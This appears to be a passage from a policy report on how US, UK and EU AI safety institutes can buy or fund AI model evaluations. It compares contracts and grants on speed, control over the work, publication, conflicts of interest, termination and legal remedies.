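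Wiley Rein expects the rewrite to have some of its biggest effects on commercial buying, where it removes requirements and changes the rules for how officials talk to suppliers. This should help CAISI, since NIST treats many evaluation services as commercial. But Congress's rules on competition and advertising still apply, and CAISI will still have to decide what it wants to test.

Small purchases also benefit from a routine inflation adjustment in October 2025, which raised the general ceiling for simplified purchases from $250,000 to $350,000 and the ceiling for commercial services from $7.5 million to $9 million. A $300,000 test now falls below both. The effect on evaluation may be small, because NIST's chemical and biological agreements already fitted under the old commercial ceiling.

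Agencies also slowed new awards in fiscal 2025 and spent more through contracts they already had, according to Bloomberg Government's *IT Buying Consolidation Slows Use of Governmentwide Contracts* (2026). The average order under governmentwide contracts rose from $394,000 to $429,000. A White House push to centralise purchasing explains at least part of these changes, so they do not prove that orders are faster, but they do mean that more officials are used to placing them.

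### Adding a task to an existing award

The two instruments differ most in speed after the first award. Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March and CAISI wants to know whether the model can plan a chemical attack. If CAISI already has a contract with an option for one more model test at a set price, it could use the option by 21 March if it met the Interior Department's target. A competitive order would take until between 15 April and 29 June.

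An option is this quick only if CAISI described and priced the extra tests when it first bought, and included them when it compared the bids. The option might cover three more models, each tested on the same 200 tasks with a report in four weeks. An option for "any future evaluation" would be too vague for suppliers to price.

Orders are slower than options but more flexible. The first test is delayed because CAISI has to compete the arrangement and then each order. If the arrangement takes 114 days, as NIST's did from solicitation to award, and each order takes 60, CAISI awards the first order after 174 days. A separate contract would take only 114 days at the same pace. Each later order takes 60 days instead of the 114 for a separate contract, so CAISI has saved time overall by the third test.

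The AI Office has accepted a similar trade-off. Its process took 281 days, but the tender provides for complex evaluations on demand, and SecureBio expects its work to last three years. The Office should therefore not need to repeat the process each time it has concerns about a new model.

A grant has no equivalent of an order, but the researchers may choose to add the new model to their study. If it fits the approved plan and budget, they can usually start the same day, which is faster than under any contract. Changing the project's aims requires the agency's approval, and adding money requires an amendment to the award. Under a cooperative agreement, CAISI's scientists and the university could agree at their next meeting to include the model in their joint experiments.

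An existing grant saves no time if CAISI wants the test for its own decision. CAISI would then be buying a service, which requires a contract, even if it has none in place.

### When a grant saves time

A grant is likely to be faster when a suitable programme is already open and a researcher has a proposal ready. NIST's Measurement Science and Engineering programme took applications on a rolling basis in 2026, so a university did not have to wait for CAISI to write a notice. If NIST processed the application in 71 days, as its physics programme planned to, the university would be ready to start 43 days sooner than NIST's chemical and biological contractors were ready to take orders.

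That advantage disappears if CAISI has to create the programme first. The usual 60 days for applications and 71 days for the rest add up to 131 days, 17 more than the contract took from solicitation to award. CAISI would also have to write the funding notice and get an appointee to approve it. In the UK, a new AISI grant competition is unlikely to be faster than a call-off from an existing purchasing system.

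Agencies can sometimes award a grant without competition, for example when only one laboratory has the necessary skills. They can also buy from a single supplier on similar grounds, so the possibility of skipping competition is a poor reason to choose a grant over a contract, or the reverse.

One advantage of grants is that work can start before the award. US grant rules let an agency allow a recipient to charge for costs incurred up to 90 days earlier. A large university could use this to hire a researcher while NIST finishes its checks. If the award fell through, the university would have to cover those costs itself, which a five-person non-profit may not be able to afford.

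For repeated tests of new models, even a quick grant programme is slower than a contract with options or an arrangement with suppliers already in place. CAISI can set up either the contract or the arrangement before it knows which model it will need to test.

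## Keeping control of the work

A procurement contract gives an agency the firmest right to a particular piece of work, but it can leave the agency less free to change that work than some grants do. AISI can change the scope of a project it supports by giving reasonable written notice, while a US agency that buys a commercial test normally needs the evaluator's agreement to change anything. An official who wants control therefore has to check the specific terms of the agreement as well as choose between a grant and a contract.

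The table lists the rule behind each of the main powers. The contract clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and follow its long-standing numbering, which an agency's interim text may change. AISI's terms come from DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard agreement for the Alignment Project. The last column uses the European Commission's model conditions for service contracts. The special conditions for a particular AI Office lot can override these model conditions.

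| Power | US contract (FAR) | US assistance (2 CFR) | AISI grant | Commission contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the tasks | Statement of work | 200.211 | Annexes 3 and 4 | Tender specifications |
| Reject poor work | 52.212-4(a), 52.246-4 | 200.339 | Clauses 6.2 and 23.2 | II.16 |
| Change the scope | 52.212-4(c), 52.243-1 | 200.308 | Clause 2.4 | II.11 |
| Restrict publication | 52.227-17 | 200.338 | Clause 12 | II.8 |
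| Manage conflicts of interest | Subpart 9.5 | 200.112 | Clause 10 | II.7 |
| Pay a profit | 15.404-4 | 200.400(g) | Clause 5 | Agreed price |
| Stop the work | 52.212-4(l), 52.249-2 | 200.340 | Clause 23.6 | II.18 |

### Setting the tasks and rejecting bad ones

Under a contract, the agency describes the tasks it wants and checks what it receives. Suppose a company sells CAISI 200 hacking tasks as a commercial service, and 30 of them have wrong answers. CAISI can insist that the company redo those 30 at no extra cost. But it can reject only work that falls short of the contract. If the tasks turn out to be too easy and the contract set no standard of difficulty, CAISI will probably have to pay for them. A better contract might require that two experts solve each task independently and that the best model available on a named date fail at least half of the tasks.

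Contracts paid by the hour, like NIST's order with Analygence, protect the agency less. The agency can demand corrections, but it generally still pays for the extra hours, minus the profit in the hourly rate.

In December 2025 DSIT ordered six months of research from RAND Europe on AI risks in critical infrastructure. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025) ranks the department's specification above RAND's bid, so the specification applies if the two conflict. The order also includes a schedule for correcting poor work.

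The AI Office's largest purchase involves groups of suppliers, and one member of a group may fail to do its share. A contract template from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, makes the members of a joint bid "jointly and severally liable". If the AI Office used the same wording for its chemical and biological lot, it could hold FAR.AI responsible for work that SecureBio failed to deliver.

Under a US assistance award, an agency has no comparable right to reject individual tasks. Section 200.339 lets it withhold payments, disallow costs or end the award if the recipient breaks the terms. Those remedies work against a university that spends the money on something else, but they help little if the university does the agreed study and writes tasks CAISI finds uninteresting.

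Under the template, AISI reviews each project monthly and can demand an improvement plan or redefine the performance measures. If it thinks progress is unsatisfactory, it can suspend payments or reclaim the whole grant, though it must give the recipient a reasonable chance to fix any problem AISI considers fixable. A recipient should make sure the measures count experiments completed rather than results achieved, because otherwise an honest negative result could look like poor progress.

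AISI also shapes projects before it signs an agreement. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, shortlisted applicants spent four weeks revising their proposals with a research sponsor. That is the best time for any funder to ask for changes, because the applicant can still refuse and look for money elsewhere.

### How assistance can leave an agency freer

The Department of Justice's petition in the housing case listed the burdens that contracts would place on HUD. HUD would have to negotiate every change with each housing agency separately, perhaps litigate it, and usually pay for it. A change too large for the original agreement, known as a cardinal change, would need a new competition. HUD would also have to put the work up for competition again regularly, because the FAR generally limits service contracts to five years, including extensions.

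HUD had none of these problems under its cooperative agreements. The housing agencies had promised to follow its requirements "as amended or revised from time to time". An agency that disliked a new requirement could leave, but could not demand more money or challenge the requirement in court as a cardinal change. HUD could also extend each two-year agreement on its own, with no five-year limit.

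The petition slightly overstates how rigid contracts are. The FAR's changes clause for noncommercial fixed-price services lets a contracting officer order a change within the general scope of the contract and settle the price afterwards. An agency can also approve a term longer than five years. But NIST treats many evaluation services as commercial, and clause 52.212-4(c) requires both sides to agree to changes in a commercial contract. CAISI is therefore likely to face the kind of negotiation the Solicitor General complained about.

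The five-year limit also applies to CAISI's chemical and biological agreements, which would reach it in August 2030 if every extension were used. By then CAISI would need a new arrangement, even if it was satisfied with all five suppliers.

HUD had this freedom because it had written a clause into its agreements that not every cooperative agreement has. Part 200 requires a recipient to get approval before changing a project's scope or objectives, but it gives the agency no general power to impose a new project. CAISI could write a clause like HUD's for a suitable purpose. For example, it could support ten laboratories that build public benchmarks and require them all to follow its security rules, including later revisions. If it learned of a new way that questions leak into training data, it could update the rules for all ten at once, whereas with ten commercial contracts it would have to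 negotiate ten amendments.

CAISI could not use the same clause to order tests for the White House, because that would still be a purchase.

### A new model in the middle of an award

Suppose an agency is paying an evaluator $300,000 for a year's work on hacking tests. After eight months, a developer releases a model that seems much better at hacking than any before it. The agency wants the evaluator to run 200 finished tasks on the model and report within two weeks.

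| Existing award | What the agency can order |
|---|---|
| US contract with a priced option for new models | The whole test, on the option's terms |
| US contract paid by the hour | The test, if running new models is within the statement of work |
| US fixed-price commercial contract without an option | Nothing until the evaluator agrees |
| US fixed-price contract for a non-commercial service | The test, if it is within the contract's general scope |
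| US grant | Nothing |
| US cooperative agreement | Its own scientists' share of the work |
| AISI grant | A change of scope on reasonable notice, if the project remains support |
| AI Office contract for on-demand tests | The test, on the terms for such orders |

A contract paid by the hour can be useful when an agency needs a new model tested for an urgent decision, because the agency can tell the engineers to work on that model next. If two engineers need 80 hours each at $180 an hour, the test costs $28,800. But the statement of work has to cover running models. If the agency hired the engineers only to write evaluation tasks, running a test may be a different service, which the agency would have to add by agreement or buy separately.

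Under a fixed-price commercial contract, the evaluator can refuse to add a test, or ask for $60,000 because it knows the agency is in a hurry. The agency has little bargaining power unless other suppliers could do the work. The two sides could still sign a change the same afternoon if they agreed on a price and the test was close enough to the original work to avoid a new competition.

Under a US grant, the agency can tell the researchers about the model and ask whether they plan to include it. Under a cooperative agreement, its own scientists can start running the shared tasks on the model immediately if the award allows that use, but they cannot order the university's team to help. If the agency needs a report for its own decision, it still has to buy one by contract.

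AISI could give notice under clause 2.4 of its grant terms and increase the grant to cover the costs. Two weeks may be reasonable notice for running finished tasks on one more model, but probably not for designing new ones. A recipient that objected could end the agreement, but only with at least 30 working days' notice (about six weeks), so the test would be due before the recipient could leave. Clause 2.4 therefore gives AISI a lot of practical power, which an official could misuse without realising it. If AISI wants the result because a minister needs an answer by Friday, it should buy the test instead.

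The AI Office can order such a test because the European Commission included on-demand evaluations in its tender. Other EU institutions order services in a similar way. The European Court of Auditors' *General conditions Service framework contract* (2023) defines an order form as a "simplified form of specific contract", so the two sides need not write a new agreement for each job. The AI Office can hold its contractors to a two-week response time if they have agreed to one.

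Even a strong contract does not make every test possible in two weeks. Running 200 tasks that are already built might take a few days, but an uplift study needs novices, supervision and often ethical approval, and rushing it could produce a misleading answer. The evaluator also needs the developer to give it access. The usual remedies for lateness don't help much, because a price reduction does little for an official who had to decide without the report.

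### Publication and secrets

The FAR's general data clause, 52.227-14, usually lets a contractor publish data it first produces under a US federal contract, subject to exceptions such as export controls and restrictions written into the contract. An agency that wants to keep a question set private therefore needs a stricter term, such as clause 52.227-17, which bars the contractor from releasing data first produced under the contract without the contracting officer's written permission. In a commercial purchase, the official should check that the contract includes such a restriction.

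A developer will usually want its own protection before it lets outsiders test an unreleased model, so the evaluator might sign a confidentiality agreement with the developer as well as a contract with the agency. The two agreements should be consistent, because if the developer forbids the evaluator from disclosing a dangerous ability of the model to anyone, the evaluator cannot give the agency the report it paid for.

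EU contracts tend to define confidential information broadly. Under the European Court of Auditors' *General Conditions for the Service Contract*, it includes information that either side receives from the other or gains access to while doing the work, unless it is already public. A similar term in an AI Office contract would cover a developer's documents that the Office passed to its contractor.

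Under US assistance awards, section 200.338 limits when an agency may keep a recipient's records from the public. The agency must show that, if the records were its own, it would have kept them confidential and they would have been exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Records containing a developer's trade secrets could meet that test, but embarrassment to the agency would not be enough.

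Since 1985, federal policy under National Security Decision Directive 189 has been that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification where national security requires control. An agency can still ask a grant recipient to omit hazardous details or delay a paper briefly, but a right to veto the whole paper would be much harder to reconcile with a grant.

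On a fair reading, AISI's terms allow the recipient to publish its findings. The duty of secrecy protects only information belonging to DSIT, the recipient owns the material it produces, and the costs of publishing research are eligible for payment. But the definition of confidential information includes anything "developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities", which sounds like it covers the findings, so before the project starts it would be sensible for the recipient to get AISI to confirm that it can publish.

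Ownership also differs between grants and contracts. AISI's grant recipients own their work, but DSIT gets an irrevocable licence to use, publish and sell it in support of other projects. US grant recipients generally keep their copyright and give the government a licence for federal purposes. Under the Commission's model contract, the EU owns the results.

### Conflicts of interest and profit

Many evaluators also work for the companies whose models they test, so an agency needs a way to find and manage conflicts of interest. US contract law recognises three main kinds, all of which could easily arise in AI evaluation. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer may hesitate to criticise that developer's model. An evaluator that helps CAISI write a testing standard could write it to suit its own product. An evaluator that sees several developers' unreleased models could use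 what it learns to win other business. The contracting officer must avoid or reduce significant conflicts, for example by requiring separate teams or barring the evaluator from some later work.

For assistance awards, Part 200 requires the awarding agency to have a conflict-of-interest policy and the recipient to disclose potential conflicts. It leaves most details to the agency, so CAISI would have to put any stricter rule in the award.

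AISI's grant terms forbid activities that conflict "or could conflict" with the recipient's duties under the grant. That could cover almost any evaluator with a developer as a client, so AISI will need to apply the rule sensibly if it wants experienced recipients. Its power to refuse outside contributions to a project is more precise. For example, if a developer offers to pay a third of the cost of a study of its own safeguards, AISI can tell the recipient not to take the money.

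Contracts suit companies that need to make a profit. When an agency pays costs plus a fixed fee, federal law limits the fee to 15% of estimated costs for research and 10% for most other services. On such a research contract, a company with estimated costs of $400,000 could earn a fee of up to $60,000.

Under section 200.400(g), a recipient of US assistance may not keep a profit unless the award expressly allows it. AISI's scheme accepts companies but pays only for eligible costs. It covers 100% of these, normally between £50,000 and £1 million per project, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*.

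A grant that covers every cost can still leave a small evaluator short of cash, because AISI pays monthly in arrears and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. Suppose an evaluator spends £50,000 a month. It claims January's costs in mid-February, AISI approves the claim at the end of February, and the money arrives at the end of March. By then the evaluator has spent £150,000 of its own money. An evaluator without savings may turn down the grant, which leaves AISI with fewer to choose from.

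### When the government ends a contract

US agencies can end almost any contract for their own convenience, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The contractor has well-established rights in return. Under a commercial contract, the agency pays a share of the price that reflects work already done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination.

Suppose CAISI ends a $400,000 commercial contract when the evaluator has done 60% of the work. The evaluator has spent $220,000 and cannot cancel $15,000 of cloud computing that it booked for later tests. CAISI owes it $240,000 for the work and probably the $15,000 as well. That would total $255,000 and leave the evaluator a profit of $20,000 after it pays for the computing. The evaluator cannot claim the profit it hoped to make on the other 40%.

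The FAR has a more detailed procedure for non-commercial fixed-price contracts. The contractor has up to a year to propose a settlement, which can include its costs, a reasonable profit on completed work and the expense of closing down the contract. The agency can reduce the payment if the contractor would have lost money on the contract.

A contractor that disputes the amount first submits a claim to the contracting officer. If the officer rejects it, the contractor has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The contractor will rarely persuade a judge that the termination itself was wrong unless the agency acted in bad faith or abused its discretion. But both sides know which forums can hear the dispute and roughly what the contractor can recover.

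The Commission's model contract lists grounds for termination, such as serious breach, and the special conditions can also allow either side to end the contract by giving notice. An evaluator bidding for AI Office work should check whether they do before it hires staff for a multi-year project.

### When the government ends a grant

Section 200.340 lets an agency end an award under the award's own terms, including, "to the extent authorized by law", when the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". Since 2025 agencies have relied on this wording to end large numbers of grants. Until recently, most US researchers had assumed that an agency would end a grant early only if they broke its terms. Many recipients have argued that an agency cannot use priorities it adopted after making the award.

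President Trump's August 2025 order went further and required agencies to include termination for convenience in discretionary grants. The exact terms of an award therefore matter more to an evaluator than the general reputation of grants. A two-year study of Chinese models might fit the agency's priorities at the start but not a year later.

A grant recipient also gets less than a contractor when the agency terminates the award. If the evaluator in the last example had a $400,000 grant instead of a contract, it could normally recover its $220,000 of allowable costs and the $15,000 it could not cancel, for a total of $235,000 with no profit. It generally could not recover costs it took on after the termination.

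Under AISI's terms, either side can end the grant at any time with at least 30 working days' notice. In the template, DSIT shortened this from three months. DSIT accepts no liability for the consequences and will not pay the recipient's costs of dismissing staff. The ordinary dispute procedure does not cover DSIT's right to withhold money or end the grant.

Suppose a small laboratory employs five researchers for £6,000 a month each, with three months' notice in their contracts. AISI's notice period covers about half of that time, so the laboratory would have to find roughly £45,000 for the rest unless it had other work for them. It could reduce the risk by matching the researchers' notice periods to the grant's or by asking AISI to restore the three months. Other AISI grants may have different terms, since the Challenge Fund has a separate agreement for international recipients.

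### Where a recipient can sue

A US evaluator that loses a grant may find it difficult to determine which court should hear its case. Federal district courts can set aside unlawful agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The Court of Federal Claims can award money for a broken contract, but it generally cannot order an agency to restore a research programme. Recipients usually prefer a district court because they want the project restored. The government has argued that their claims are really contract claims and belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

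The Department of Education had ended grants for training teachers, and a district judge had temporarily ordered it to restore them. On 4 April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four. It found that the Administrative Procedure Act probably did not let a district court enforce a contractual duty to pay money, and that the claim probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

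*NIH v. American Public Health Association* concerned research grants that the National Institutes of Health had ended because of new policies. On 21 August 2025, with Justice Barrett casting the deciding vote on both points, the Court concluded that the district court probably could not hear the challenge to the terminations but probably could hear the challenge to the agency guidance behind them. Both Supreme Court decisions were emergency rulings made before the cases had finished, though lower courts have treated them as strong guidance.

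Appeals courts applied this division in January 2026. The First Circuit let a district court hear universities' challenge to an NIH cap on overhead payments, because the universities contested a rule for all grants. The Fourth Circuit overturned orders restoring grants to a group of non-profits and cities, because it saw their APA claims as disputes over their grant agreements.

The Federal Circuit then considered when someone can sue for grant money in the Court of Federal Claims without relying on a contract. In *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. United States* (Moore, 2026), more than 300 restaurants and other businesses sued for money from a $28.6 billion pandemic fund to which they had applied on the first day. Congress had ordered the Small Business Administration to make awards in the order it received applications, but the businesses said it paid applicants in the order it finished processing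 them. The fund ran out before they got anything.

The court let the case continue because the law said "shall" and set each payment by comparing a business's income in 2019 and 2020. The businesses were therefore seeking a definite sum for a past loss. Moore contrasted this with an earlier case about housing grants for Native American tribes, where the money came with conditions and continuing federal supervision. The Court of Federal Claims could not hear that claim because the tribes were really asking for a continuing relationship with the government.

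A research grant for AI evaluation looks much more like the tribes' grants. NIST's director can choose whether to make such awards, the money pays for future work, and the recipient must report on that work. If CAISI ended an evaluator's grant, the evaluator would therefore probably have to argue that its award was a contract.

That argument may fail because some judges on the Court of Federal Claims have found that assistance agreements were not contracts they could enforce, since the government received no direct benefit in return. A careful official justifying a grant tries to show that the government will receive no such benefit, so the stronger the case for using a grant, the harder it may be for the recipient to sue over it. The recipient can answer that its promises to do the study, report on it and follow federal rules are enough to make a contract, but it cannot be sure of winning.

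After these rulings, a recipient that wants money for a terminated award should expect to go to the Court of Federal Claims, while one challenging a general policy can usually go to a district court. Pursuing both is risky because section 1500 of title 28 bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while a case based on substantially the same facts is pending in another court. Appeals courts are still deciding which cases belong in which court, so a recipient needs current advice for its region before it files. A contractor faces much less uncertainty because Congress settled decades ago where its disputes go.

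### Independence from the government

Advocates of outside scrutiny of AI often stress the evaluator's freedom to choose its questions and publish the answers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers' terms of service discourage independent research, and that developers' own access schemes are a poor substitute. They want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. They focus on pressure from companies, but a government can also have reasons to suppress a result, since it may have bought the model for its own use or promised voters that the model is safe.

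A grant helps with this problem because the evaluator gets paid whether or not the agency accepts its conclusions. If a university finds that CAISI's own tests miss dangerous behaviour, it can publish the finding. The public might never see the same finding in a private report that only CAISI could release, especially since publication of CAISI's research has reportedly been halted.

The opposing argument is based on what governments need. Whittlestone and Clark, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), call for governments to measure AI systems themselves so that they can respond sooner and with better information. Papers on subjects that researchers chose would not meet that need. An enforcer also needs tests that developers haven't seen, which is why the European Commission asked for tools that are private to it.

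Some findings should arguably also be kept secret. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe question whether the practice of disclosing software flaws suits AI research. A company can often fix a software flaw soon after someone reports it, but society may have no quick fix for a new way to misuse AI. If an evaluator discovers that a freely downloadable model can guide a novice through making a toxin, publishing the exact method would help people who want to make one, and nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

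Each argument is persuasive for a different kind of work. The toxin test belongs in a contract with strict secrecy. A study of whether government testers overlook such abilities should be public, and the testers should not control it. A government should pay for both, because the contract gives it answers it can use and the public study allows outsiders to tell it when those answers are wrong.

Grants also protect independence less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Under AISI's terms, DSIT can suspend or reclaim a grant if an employee of the recipient "brings the Authority into disrepute". AISI may never use that clause against a critic, but it could still discourage criticism from a small laboratory that depends on the grant. In the US, the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may not use a funding condition to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme.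 But an agency can still decline to renew the award, and the recipient would struggle to prove that its speech was the reason.

An official can write a contract that lets the evaluator publish. The agency could own the private tasks and the detailed report, while the evaluator has the right to publish its methods and overall scores after 60 days. During that time, the agency could ask the evaluator to remove specific passages, giving a written security reason for each. The evaluator should secure the right to publish before signing, because the agency has little reason to grant it afterwards.
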